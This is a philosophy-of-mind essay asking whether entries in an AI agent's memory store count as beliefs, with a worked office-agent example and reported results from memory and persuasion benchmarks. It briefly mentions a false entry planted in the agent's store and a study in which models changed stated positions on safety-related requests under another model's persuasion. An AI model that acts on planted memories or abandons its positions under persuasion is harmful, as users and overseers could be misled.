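Schwitzgebel denies that people have a "warehouse" in which a belief might be stored whether or not it shows in what they do. An agent's retrieval store is something like such a warehouse, and an inspector can open it and read A. A dispositionalist can reply that the file causes the agent's dispositions but is not itself the belief. If A is in the store but duplicates of other notes crowd it out of every search, the agent never acts on it. A representationalist might still ascribe the belief, but a dispositionalist would not. If someone has deleted A but the agent still sends every driver to Dock 4 because it checks the live schedule each time, a dispositionalist would ascribe the belief, while a representationalist might not.

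Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, question the advantage Schwitzgebel claims over representationalism. A representationalist can say that a note the agent finds only sometimes is fully stored, and that only the agent's access to it varies. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, distinguishes the beliefs people attribute to each other in everyday life from the internal states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs, and recommends interpretivism only for the everyday kind. This suggests that the right theory depends on who is asking. A manager who wants to know whether drivers will reach the right dock needs an everyday attribution, while an engineer tracing a fault needs to know the agent's internal states.

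### Activating an old belief or forming a new one

Robert Audi, in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), distinguishes a belief that someone already holds but isn't thinking about from a disposition to form one. Most people have never considered whether a giraffe would fit in a mailbox. They would judge at once that it wouldn't, but perhaps they form that belief only when asked. They already believe, however, that they live on a certain street. If someone asked the office agent whether deliveries go to the roof, it could work out from A that they don't. Until then, it has only a disposition to form that belief. It is harder to decide whether the agent already believes A or has only a disposition to form that belief too.

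One reason to think the agent already believes A is that the note states the answer in full, so there is nothing to work out. The agent also accepted the information when the manager gave it on Tuesday. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask those who think a belief begins only when a person recalls it to say what about the person's earlier state explains why the answer came so easily. In the agent's case, the explanation is the note, and an account of the agent's state on Thursday that left it out would not explain why the agent says "Dock 4" on Friday.

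On the other hand, the model processes A the same way it processes an email that has just arrived. It interprets the words together with everything else in the context window, and it may reject them. If an outsider had planted the note overnight, the same steps would lead to the same answer, but the agent would not be reactivating an earlier belief. So retrieval alone can't show that the agent already believed A.

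In *Epistemic Presentism*, Palermos goes further and proposes that there are no dispositional beliefs, so people believe and know things only in the present. This would avoid an awkward consequence that critics see in the extended mind, that people know what is on websites they trust before looking it up. But it also means that someone asleep doesn't believe Paris is the capital of France, and that the agent doesn't believe A or D while they are inactive.

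Elga and Rayo consider a compromise in which a memory becomes a belief only when the person recalls it. On this view, A would be a memory on Thursday and a belief on Friday. They point out that we would still have to say which questions bring the memory back.

The two sides can agree on every step of how retrieval works. Their disagreement is easier to settle by looking at how the agent treats what it retrieves. If the agent reads A and sends the driver to Dock 4 without further checks, the fact that it accepted the information on Tuesday still helps explain its action, and it makes sense to say that retrieval activated a belief. If it weighs A against other evidence each time, each retrieval is more like a new judgment. The first retrieval of B also looks like the start of a new belief, because the agent had not accepted that passage before.

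For some purposes, the difference doesn't matter. Elga and Rayo use Rohit Parikh's comparison to book buyers, some of whom care only that a book ships quickly, not whether the seller had it in stock or printed it on demand. A driver waiting at the gate is in a similar position.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo argue that listing the information someone has isn't enough, because the same information can be available for one purpose and not for another. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which were sorted by number instead of name. They contained the same listings as ordinary phone books but made it easy to find out who had a given number.

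People can also recall a fact when asked one question but not when asked another. Elga and Rayo describe Jack, who rarely sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows her, he replies at once that she is the person in apartment 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't say. Saying that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H suggests that he can answer both questions, and saying that he doesn't believe it suggests that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo instead use an access table, which lists the information a person has available for each prompt or purpose.

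The two questions about the printer give the office agent a similar table, provided its retriever returns only the best match:

| Prompt | Information available to the agent |
|---|---|
| "Where should the driver bring the new printer?" | Deliveries go to Dock 4 |
| "Where should the driver bring the printer that replaces the refunded one?" | The refund policy, and nothing about docks |

The store is the same in both rows. If the agent simply believes A, it should answer both questions correctly, and if it simply doesn't, it should answer neither correctly. Uncertainty doesn't explain the results either, because the agent answers the question about the new printer without hesitation.

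Real tables need broader rows. Elga and Rayo warn that a table with too many narrow rows is just a list of behaviors and explains little, while one with too few rows misses real differences in what the subject does. In the example store, one row could cover the delivery questions for which A is the best match, and another could cover the rest. An assessor who can't see the vectors could find similar groups by trying different wordings and use them as rows, since Elga and Rayo don't require the rows to match the mechanism.

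*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) develops a version with degrees of confidence. Each choice condition has its own credence function, which assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and the rational action is the one with the highest expected utility according to that function. Suppose that sending a driver to the right dock has a utility of 10, sending one to the wrong dock has a utility of −10, and asking the warehouse has a utility of 5. For the question about the new printer, the agent retrieves A and gives Dock 4 a probability of 0.97. Sending the driver there has an expected utility of 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 10 = 9.4, which is higher than 5, so the agent does it. For the refunded printer, the agent finds nothing about docks and gives each of four docks a probability of 0.25. Sending the driver to any of them has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10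 = −5, so the agent asks the warehouse. Each choice is rational given the information available for it.

As a rough guide, Elga and Rayo propose ascribing a belief to the agent if its table predicts enough of the dispositions that people associate with that belief, an idea they take from Schwitzgebel. They reject rules such as "the agent believes A if A appears in any row of its table", though they find them tempting. If the retriever returned the two best matches, the agent would find A for both questions about the printer, and it would be natural to say that it believes A. If the retriever returns only one match and many customers ask about replacements, "Does it believe A?" may have no single answer, in which case the table describes the agent better than "yes" or "no".

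An access table can also show conflicts. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of lineups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. The office agent could be like this if its store still contained the old note about Dock 2, and some wordings of a question retrieved "Dock 2" while others retrieved "Dock 4". Access tables would distinguish this agent from one that gave the two answers the other way round, and so sent different drivers to the wrong dock. Saying that the agent was confused about docks would be equally true of both.

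*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts Elga and Rayo's approach with one that explains limited access by how thinkers process representations. Both fit the office agent, because the information it has depends on the prompt, and its access is limited when a search fails to bring a stored representation to the model.

### What philosophers say about AI

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini come closest to addressing unretrieved entries. They discuss AI agents that Park and colleagues (2023) placed in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent's program records its observations, reflections and plans as sentences in a "memory stream", and a language model helps select the ones that matter at a given time. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked them which activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best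 candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence stating P in its memory stream.

This applies to sentences that the agent isn't currently using, so it supports the claim that the office agent believes A. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also say that the right dispositions accompany the sentence, and unreliable retrieval casts doubt on that. So their argument doesn't support saying that the agent believes a sentence its searches keep missing.

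In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations. One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. A separate program, called a probe, used the model's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires. Their argument about representation concerns activations, so it applies to A only once the note is in the context window. It is reasonable to infer that the model then represents deliveries as going to Dock 4, but the argument provides no evidence about the days before.

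Murray Shanahan is more cautious about the word "belief". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), he says his concern is when it is appropriate to use the word, not what models really are. He thinks its original use is in situations where someone finds something out, for example by going to see whether a pot is full of water, and acts differently as a result. A simple chatbot can't go and look, but less caution is needed as systems gain the ability to process images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he mentions persistent memory among further enhancements that might justify talk of needs, desires and selfhood.

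Applying these remarks to A requires an inference. When the agent reads the note, it consults a record of what the manager said rather than looking at the dock. By Shanahan's standard, talk of belief would be more appropriate for an agent that could check a camera at the dock and correct the note.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a way to avoid the dispute about whether AI systems really have beliefs. A system has a "quasi-belief" that P if its behavior can be interpreted as that of something that believes P. Interpretivists define belief this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as calling quasi-beliefs "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. On this account, an assessor can say that the office agent quasi-believes A without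 deciding whether it has a mind. But the difficulty about retrieval remains, because the agent can be interpreted as believing A when it answers one question about the printer but not when it answers the other.

Chalmers also considers what has these quasi-beliefs. The machines that process a conversation can change from one reply to the next, so he favors a "thread", a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation history from the one before. He describes this link as roughly a memory relation. Tuesday's chat with the manager and Friday's chat with the driver are then different threads, because Friday's session starts with a fresh context window. If the subject is Friday's thread, it learns about Dock 4 when it retrieves the note, but if the subject is the whole agent, it has had the note since Tuesday. Chalmers defines threads by conversation history, so treating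 a shared store as another such link extends his view.

Jonathan Birch doubts that there is a lasting subject even within one conversation. According to the post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, he compares the situation to that of a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. A detailed transcript of the earlier appointments would not make the new doctor the same person as the last one. The post replies that many other things influence a doctor's state of mind, whereas a model is influenced only by its weights, which stay the same, and the text it receives. This reply is weaker for separate sessions, because the model then receives only a few retrieved notes instead of the whole history. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the characters people talk to are real, and suggests that it may be useful to treat them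 as having beliefs that continue through a conversation. It also leaves open whether anything continues from one session to the next.

### Too many possible interpretations

An old objection to interpretivism, which draws on W. V. O. Quine and Davidson, is that behavior doesn't determine a unique set of beliefs. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies this point to AI agents and to the "thought log" that Chalmers wants researchers to build. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires explain an agent's behavior equally well, the content of the log depends on the interpreter's choices. For example, the office agent may send drivers to Dock 4 because it believes that deliveries go there, or because it believes only that this is in its notes and wants to follow them.

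An assessor can test some of these alternatives by copying the agent and putting the copies in different situations. One copy could receive a photograph of Dock 4 bricked up, with the note left unchanged. An agent that only wants to follow its notes should still send the driver there, while one that believes deliveries go to Dock 4 should change its mind or ask the warehouse.

Other interpretations will survive any such test. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* concludes that one must either give up interpretivism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation. The contents of the store could supply one, since an interpreter can prefer beliefs that match what the agent has written down. But an interpretivist who relies on this has moved some way toward representationalism. Someone who only needs to predict where drivers will go doesn't need to know which of the surviving interpretations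 is correct.

### Dispositions that change with the conversation

Another objection is that a model's dispositions are too unstable to count as beliefs. Congdon points out that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, and concludes that they are context-dependent predictions more than psychological states. Role-play is a weak example, because an actor who plays a villain doesn't change their beliefs either. Changes that nobody asked the model to make are stronger evidence for the objection.

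Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured such changes. They asked models for their position on an issue, gave them a task that filled the context window with text, and then asked again. They also tested behavior by having the models choose actions that implied a position. In some tasks, another model spent up to ten rounds trying to change the first model's mind, through open debate or a set technique such as appealing to facts or empathy. These conversations covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, with three runs for each pair of models. In other tasks, the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, or researched those figures themselves, and then answered 51 political survey questions.

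The table gives the percentage of positions and actions that changed after debate and after reading. The experimenters did not use Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 in the debates.

| Model | Debate: stated position | Debate: action | Reading: stated position | Reading: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
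| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

When the other model appealed to facts, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7 percent of cases. Research changed models' stated positions less than reading did, with changes of between 1.7 and 10.8 percent. Stated positions and actions often changed by different amounts, so a model's answer about its position only imperfectly predicts what it will do.

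Geng and colleagues also tested whether specific information in the readings caused the changes by replacing the sentences most relevant to each survey question with a marker. For Grok 4 and a selection of conservative texts, the rate of change had been 90 percent, and it stayed between 83 and 90 percent whether they removed 10 sentences or 200. They conclude that the general framing of the text mattered more than particular facts. If so, a long document on another subject could affect how an agent responds to an unchanged entry.

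This is good evidence that a model's opinions can shift during a conversation, but it's weaker evidence against saying that the office agent believes A. The two models already disagreed on the safety requests, and the other questions concerned morals and politics, where people also change their minds after a debate. The experiments didn't test whether models abandon plain facts, such as a dock number. In reply to the general objection, Chalmers says that a core of consistent behavior is enough for an interpreter to ascribe many quasi-beliefs to a model, even if the model is too inconsistent in some areas to have any there.

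Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately and did not study how long they lasted. Since conversations don't alter the weights, a new session without the earlier text should start from the model's original position, whereas a persuaded person usually remembers the argument the next day. The new opinion is confined to the conversation unless the agent writes it to its store. Note A is more durable because later sessions can retrieve it.

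### Verdicts on the four items

The table applies the theories to the agent while it formats a spreadsheet, with A, B and C in its store but not in its context window. The table assumes that ordinary questions usually retrieve each entry and that the agent acts on what it retrieves.

The theories disagree about whether it matters how entry C got into the store. Schwitzgebel holds that only a person's present dispositions matter, however they came about, so the agent can believe C even though an outsider planted it. The agent would then have a false belief about the supplier's account. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that the way beliefs are acquired helps determine what counts as a belief, so their view could exclude C.

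| Theory | Note A (Dock 4) | Passage B (refunds) | Entry C (planted account) | Fact D (Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker's dispositionalism | Yes, for questions that retrieve it | Yes, for questions that retrieve it | Yes, a false belief, if the agent would pay that account | Yes |
| Schwitzgebel's stereotype | In between, and closer to belief the more questions retrieve it | In between, as for A | In between, as for A | Close to belief, but borderline without conscious experience |
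| Interpretivism | Yes, if belief predicts behavior better than a description of the search does | As for A | As for A, but the belief is false | Yes |
| Representationalism | Possibly, if the agent also reasons with it and revises it | Possibly, as for A | Doubtful, because of how it entered the store | Possibly, if the weights hold the right kind of representation |
| Palermos's presentism | Not while inactive | Not while inactive | Not while inactive | Not while inactive |

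## Testing whether a stored entry is found and used

Most verdicts in the last table rest on the assumption that the agent usually finds and uses the entry. An assessor can check this for a single entry, such as note A, without deciding which theory of belief is right.

### A test for one entry

The assessor first lists requests that A should affect, such as a driver asking where to unload, a supplier asking for directions for tomorrow's pallet, or a colleague asking the agent to book a forklift for Thursday. The wording should vary, and some requests should depend on the dock without mentioning deliveries. None should mention notes or files, because that could prompt a search the agent would not otherwise make. Each request needs a fresh session, because A may otherwise still be in the context window from the previous one. The assessor can also add a few requests to which A is irrelevant,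 such as a delivery to another company's site, to catch an agent that sends everything to Dock 4.

For each request, the assessor records whether the agent searched its store, whether the search returned A, and whether A changed what the agent did. Suppose the agent searches in 90 percent of relevant situations, 80 percent of those searches return A, and the agent uses A in 90 percent of the cases where it finds it. Then A guides the agent's action in about 65 percent of relevant situations:

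0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

Out of 1,000 situations, the agent fails to search in 100, searches but misses note A in 180, and finds A but doesn't use it in 72. It therefore acts without the note in 352 situations, more than a third, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. The success rates for searching, finding and using the note correspond roughly to three of the features of Otto's notebook: constant use, direct availability and automatic endorsement.

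A small test gives only a rough estimate. If A guided the agent in 26 of 40 situations, also 65 percent, the true rate could plausibly be from 50 to 78 percent.

### Why asking directly gives too high a figure

Asking the agent "What do your notes have about the delivery dock?" is quicker, but it can overstate how often the agent finds and uses the note in its normal work. The question tells the agent to search, uses nearly the same words as the note, and asks only for its contents. The three rates might then be 100, 99 and 99 percent, for a total of 98 percent, even though the agent still sends out a third of its drivers without using the note.

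Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with 125 tasks in *Keep It InMind*. In one, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons usually contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, although the request doesn't mention nuts or health. The researchers placed each fact in the middle of a long series of conversations, with 38 more sessions after it. They then asked for the fact directly and, separately, made the request that depended on it. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers. The table shows results, in percent, for some of the memory systems, using the stronger of two embedding models, and for two comparisons without a search.

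| Set-up | Correct when asked directly | Fact in window for the indirect request | Indirect answer took account of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| A-Mem | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| MemoryOS | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| A-RAG | 93.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Summary file always in the window | 98.4 | – | 68.8 |
| Fact placed in the window by the experimenters | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |

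The model could usually make the connection when it had the fact, so most failures happened in the search. More searching didn't help much. A-RAG can search up to fifteen times per request, but its searches start from the request, and a request about macarons doesn't resemble a note about a nut allergy. To find the note, the agent would have to infer that macarons contain nuts and then search for whether the user can eat them.

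Li and colleagues made these cases hard on purpose, discarding 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact too closely resembled the request. A driver's question about where to unload resembles A, so the office agent should do much better on it. The forklift booking is closer to the macaron case.

Direct questions can overstate how well a model uses its memories, even when it doesn't have to search for them. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Remember*, tested companion chatbots on 310 situations in which a good reply would reflect something from earlier conversations. The reply didn't have to mention those conversations. It could, for example, keep a distance that the user had once asked for. When the experimenters put the right memories into the context window, the model answered 96.7 percent of direct questions about such memories but used them in only 50.7 percent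 of the situations. Their system, in which a small model first infers what the user may need, reached 59.0 percent.

### What the standard memory tests measure

The best-known tests of long-term memory mostly use direct questions. LongMemEval has 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports a score of 95.6 percent on it for its system, and *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95 percent with a locally run 27-billion-parameter model.

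Scores on this test depend heavily on the set-up. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports 75.2 percent under the test's original marking rules, and argues that many published figures can't be compared because researchers have changed the answering model, the judge or the prompts. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 58 percent with a small model and 66 percent with a larger one. Putting the whole history in the larger model's context window scored about a point higher than the best memory system.

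*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor that leaves more room for improvement. It contains 451 questions about what an agent should have learned from using particular websites, with records of up to 115 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Without the records, the answering model got about 1 percent right. The strongest ordinary retrieval method reached 48.5 percent. The best result, 72.5 percent, came from storing the records as files and having a coding agent search them, which took about two minutes per question.

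A high score on these tests is good evidence that a system can find an entry when a question calls for it, which is the second of the three rates, but weak evidence about the first. Zhu and Wu's system, for example, has an "intent gate" that decides whether a message needs a search, and questions about the past rarely test whether the gate would miss a case like the macarons. The tests also provide little evidence about endorsement, because a model that repeats a stored fact in answer to a question might not rely on that fact to pay a supplier.

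### Removing the entry and changing it

A correct action doesn't show that the stored entry produced it. In Li and colleagues' results, plain similarity search put the fact in the context window for 6.4 percent of the indirect requests, yet 16.0 percent of the answers took account of it. Some of those answers must have had another cause, such as a general habit of warning about allergens. The office agent could likewise send a driver to Dock 4 because an email in its context window mentions that dock.

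The remedy is to run the same situations on copies of the agent, with no real drivers involved. One copy keeps A, one has A deleted, and one has a version of A with "Dock 5" in place of "Dock 4". Suppose A guides the agent in 65 of 100 situations. In the other 35, the agent finds Dock 4 some other way one time in five and otherwise asks the warehouse. The results would be:

| Store contains | Sent to Dock 4 | Sent to Dock 5 | Asked the warehouse |
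|---|---|---|---|
| The original note | 72 | 0 | 28 |
| No note | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| The altered note | 7 | 65 | 28 |

The agent acts correctly 72 times with the note in place, but this count is too high because it includes seven lucky cases. Subtracting the 20 correct actions without the note gives 52, which is too low because the agent would have reached Dock 4 anyway in some of the cases where it used the note. Changing the note to say Dock 5 gives the right figure, since nothing else points to Dock 5. In practice, an email about Dock 4 might make the agent doubt the altered note, so this figure could be somewhat low too.

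*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the same three conditions to choose which entries an agent should read. For each candidate entry, GPT-4.1 answered a question without any memory, with the entry, and with an altered version of it. The method, Causal Memory Intervention, kept an entry only if it improved the answer and did at least as well as its altered version. The 87 questions came from LoCoMo, an older test based on long conversations. The store held 89 useful entries, 348 irrelevant ones and 54 false ones written to mislead.

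On a scale from 0 to 1, useful entries raised the score by 0.307 on average, while irrelevant entries lowered it by 0.009 and false ones by 0.033. False entries had a small effect partly because the model usually failed without a memory anyway. For planted entry C, an assessor should therefore compare what the agent does, such as which account it pays, as well as how often it is right. The altered versions of useful entries scored only 0.027 below the originals, which suggests that the alterations often left the important fact intact, so a test of belief needs to change that fact.

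Causal Memory Intervention succeeded on 81.6 percent of the questions, compared with 78.2 percent for similarity search and 3.4 percent with no memory. It scored candidates against the known answers and used labels marking the harmful entries, and a working agent would have neither the answers nor the labels. Someone testing A already knows the right answer, so the need for known answers doesn't prevent them from using the three comparisons as a test.

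Similarity search selected 53 of the 54 false entries, but GPT-4.1 failed on only 19 questions when using it. So on at least 34 questions, the model gave a good answer despite having a false entry in its context window, usually alongside a true one. Even this older model evidently did not endorse everything it retrieved.

### When deleting an entry changes nothing

If the agent behaves the same with and without A, it may be ignoring the note, or it may never have retrieved it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, prove that an entry's effect on an answer equals its probability of retrieval multiplied by its usefulness once retrieved, so deleting an entry that is never retrieved has no effect, however useful it would have been. The agent searches with probability 0.9 and then finds A with probability 0.8, so A's probability of retrieval is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In the simplest case,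 where the agent can't succeed without the note, A's usefulness once retrieved is 0.9.

In tests with gemini-3.7-flash, the retriever never returned 54 percent of the entries needed to answer a set of LongMemEval questions and 67 percent of those needed for LoCoMo. In the LongMemEval experiment, randomly removing entries from the store left the retrieved text unchanged more than half the time.

Behnam and Wang address this by changing what is retrieved instead of what is stored. The model's window had six places for entries, and they filled some of them with entries drawn at random with known probabilities. They then compared answers with and without each entry to estimate its usefulness. They measured how well these estimates separated needed entries from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On LongMemEval, the method raised this score from 0.54 to 0.66. On LoCoMo, where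 they estimated each entry's usefulness separately for each question, the score reached 0.78. However, they had made sure that the needed entries were among those drawn, and simple rules for choosing what to draw from missed nearly all of them.

If an experimenter placed A in the office agent's context window by hand, the test would measure the third rate, how often the agent uses the note once it has it. It would not show that the agent believed A beforehand. An agent that uses A well, but only when an experimenter supplies it, is like the library visitor, who would accept any mountain's height after reading it in the atlas.

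### Found but not used

The third rate can be low. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents that had to act on stored facts, for example by refunding an amount agreed in an earlier session. Without a store, the agents essentially never succeeded. In the hardest tasks, the fact changed between sessions and the agent needed the latest value. An agent using similarity search and an older model, gpt-4.1-mini, had the right value in its context window in 55 of these tasks but acted on it in only 30. The automatic check missed some cases of use, so the true number may be a little higher.

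A likely cause, seen in the logs, is that the search often returned the old and new values together, with no dates to tell them apart. The agent then asked the user, averaged the two or picked the old one. Stores that overwrote old values did better. With a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, the success rate in the customer-support tasks was 75 percent with similarity search and 100 percent with overwriting. The office agent would have the same problem if the old note about Dock 2 were still in its store. If it then failed to act on A, the cause would be that it had two conflicting notes and no good way to choose between them.

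Claude Opus 4.8 failed for a different reason. Even with complete records of the earlier sessions, it succeeded in only 75 percent of the customer-support tasks, while the models in the main experiment always succeeded. It quoted the agreed refund correctly but declined to pay it without a supervisor's approval, saying that the only source for the amount was its own messages repeating the user's claim. This is a clear example of an agent recalling an entry without automatically endorsing it, though it comes from a single small experiment. The caution may be sensible for a refund. Assessors who find a low rate of use need to check the logs, because the rate doesn't distinguish an agent that overlooks an entry from one that distrusts it.

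*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also finds that 61 to 62 percent of errors in three memory systems came after the search had returned the relevant memory. But in some of its tasks the memory conflicts with other evidence, so an agent could also go wrong by trusting the memory too much.

### Retrieved text against what the model already holds

Nothing in the model's weights conflicts with note A, but passage B may conflict with refund policies that the model saw in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) studied such conflicts by asking five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, and giving them a sentence with a false answer to each. In one condition, the models saw only the sentence and the question. In another, they had already answered the question in the same conversation. In a third, which used 100 of the questions,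 the instructions warned that the text might contain errors and told the models to use their own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
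| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

The first column overstates how automatically the models endorse what they read, because they knew the right answer to only 40 to 62 percent of the questions to begin with, and it is reasonable to accept a text on a subject one knows nothing about. After committing to an answer, GPT-5.5 still switched to the false answer for 95 percent of the most obscure subjects, but for only 71 percent of the best known.

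In the last column, one instruction cuts the use of a text from nearly 100 percent to 6 percent. This is a problem for the whole test, because the model may have used the text only to comply with what the task seemed to require. The office agent, too, might only be following its notes. The experiment doesn't settle whether this is mere compliance. People also rely less on a document when told it may contain errors, and we wouldn't conclude that they had trusted it only out of obedience.

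One test is whether the agent distinguishes between entries. Its store might also contain the fire-drill scenario in which deliveries go to Dock 7. If the agent sends real drivers to Dock 7 whenever the search returns that text, it is copying whatever it reads, and its use of A is poor evidence of belief. If it follows A and ignores the scenario under the same instructions, it is at least treating A as true of the real warehouse.

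### How often is often enough?

*Operative Contexts*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), separates an agent's stored memory from its "operative context", the information that guides its behavior. In a failure it calls silent contextual misalignment, an agent acts on outdated or misapplied information and the user can't tell. It proposes stress tests for abilities such as revising an entry when new information conflicts with it, applying it only where it belongs, and keeping track of how uncertain it was. For A, an assessor could check whether the agent still sends drivers to Dock 4 at a second warehouse, or whether it now treats "probably until March" as a permanent rule.

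In these terms, the 65 percent measures how reliably A gets from the store into the operative context when it matters. No percentage marks the point where belief begins. People also fail to use what they know. Someone who knows about a friend's nut allergy may still offer them a macaron, and we would say they forgot for a moment, not that they had no belief about the allergy. A fair comparison between agents and people would give both the same tasks after the same delay.

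The pattern of failures can also matter more than the average. Suppose two agents each use A 65 percent of the time. One is forgetful and uses it at that rate in every kind of situation. The other uses it every time someone asks about new goods but never when someone mentions a refund, as about a third of requests do. Behnam and Wang's results look more like the second pattern. Of the 113 entries needed for their LongMemEval questions, the retriever never or almost never returned 67 and returned 37 more than 80 percent of the time, with only nine in between. They also found that no average over past questions predicted well how much an entry would help with new ones. An assessor should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of situation, as in the rows of an access table.

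## Testing whether stored entries combine with what else the agent believes

An agent can find and use note A every time and still not connect it with its other information. Many tasks require several pieces of information at once. To book a forklift for Thursday, the office agent may need the dock number, the supplier's schedule and the rule about who may drive a forklift. It also has to change its mind about one thing when it learns another. Philosophers use the term "inferential integration" for a state's readiness to combine with the agent's other beliefs in reasoning and to change along with them. Some hold that a state must have this readiness to count as a belief.

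### States that carry information but aren't beliefs

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, separates beliefs from "subdoxastic" states, which help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. Fluent speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical, often without being able to say why, so their minds presumably store the rules of grammar in some form. Suppose a speaker comes to believe that if English has a certain rule, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A speaker who also believes that English has the rule will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but one whose mind merely stores the rule for processing speech will not.

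Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, with suitable other beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. A subdoxastic state contributes to only a few kinds of conclusion. People also can't normally bring such a state to mind, though Stich describes a possible exception. Men in an experiment saw two nearly identical photographs of a young woman and found her more attractive in the one retouched to enlarge her pupils, but couldn't say why. If someone had asked about her pupils, some of the men might have noticed the difference. Stich thinks the question would have created a new belief, whereas asking people for their mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief they already had. Before the question, a man who also believed that the woman's earlobes were enlarged would not have concluded that several of her features were enlarged.

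Note A can look much like the information about pupils. Suppose a heavy machine is due today, and the agent reads an email saying that the crane at Dock 4 is out of order. If the agent believes that deliveries go to Dock 4, it should see a problem. But if nothing prompts the agent to search its store, A plays no part in its reasoning, and it files the email without noticing the problem.

A rule of grammar never becomes available for general reasoning, whatever the speaker attends to. But once A is in the context window, the model can combine it with anything else it can read and anything in its weights. Stich's test concerns the inferences a state could take part in, so this counts in A's favor. While a document is unretrieved, it is encapsulated, because it is cut off from the agent's reasoning. Whether that encapsulation lasts depends on how readily the agent finds the document when it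 matters. An entry that is retrieved only when someone uses its wording is close to a rule of grammar, unlike one that is retrieved for the crane email.

An agent's ability to report an entry doesn't show that it combines the entry with its other beliefs. A post on the blog Brains, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who can bring a rule of syntax to mind and judge it true but still doesn't infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Similarly, an agent might quote A on request but fail to use it when booking the forklift for Dock 2.

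### A notebook that stays the same when its owner learns something

Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, uses integration to argue that Otto's notebook does not contain beliefs. He imagines Waldo, whose memory loss is milder than Otto's and who keeps some things in his head and others in a notebook. Waldo's notebook says that the museum is on 53rd Street and that its café makes a good latte. Later he hears that the museum no longer exists, and he remembers this without writing it down. Most people would then stop believing both things, but Waldo's notebook still contains them. Otto is worse off, since he may have the address on page 10 and the demolition on page 20, with nothing to connect them.

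Weiskopf argues that describing Otto as having inconsistent beliefs would make the word "belief" much less useful, because people attribute beliefs partly to predict how others will respond to news. Someone who hears that a friend has moved to another state stops expecting the old phone number to work, even if they haven't updated their address book. If Otto believed both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it is gone, it would be hard to predict what he would do next.

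The office agent has the same problem. Suppose an email on Monday says that Dock 4 has closed. While the email is in the context window, the agent can warn any driver who asks. But note A still names Dock 4, and after the session ends, the agent may retrieve that note when the next driver asks. If the agent saves the news as a separate note, its store contains two conflicting entries, like Otto's two pages. Note A stays unchanged until some process retrieves and rewrites it.

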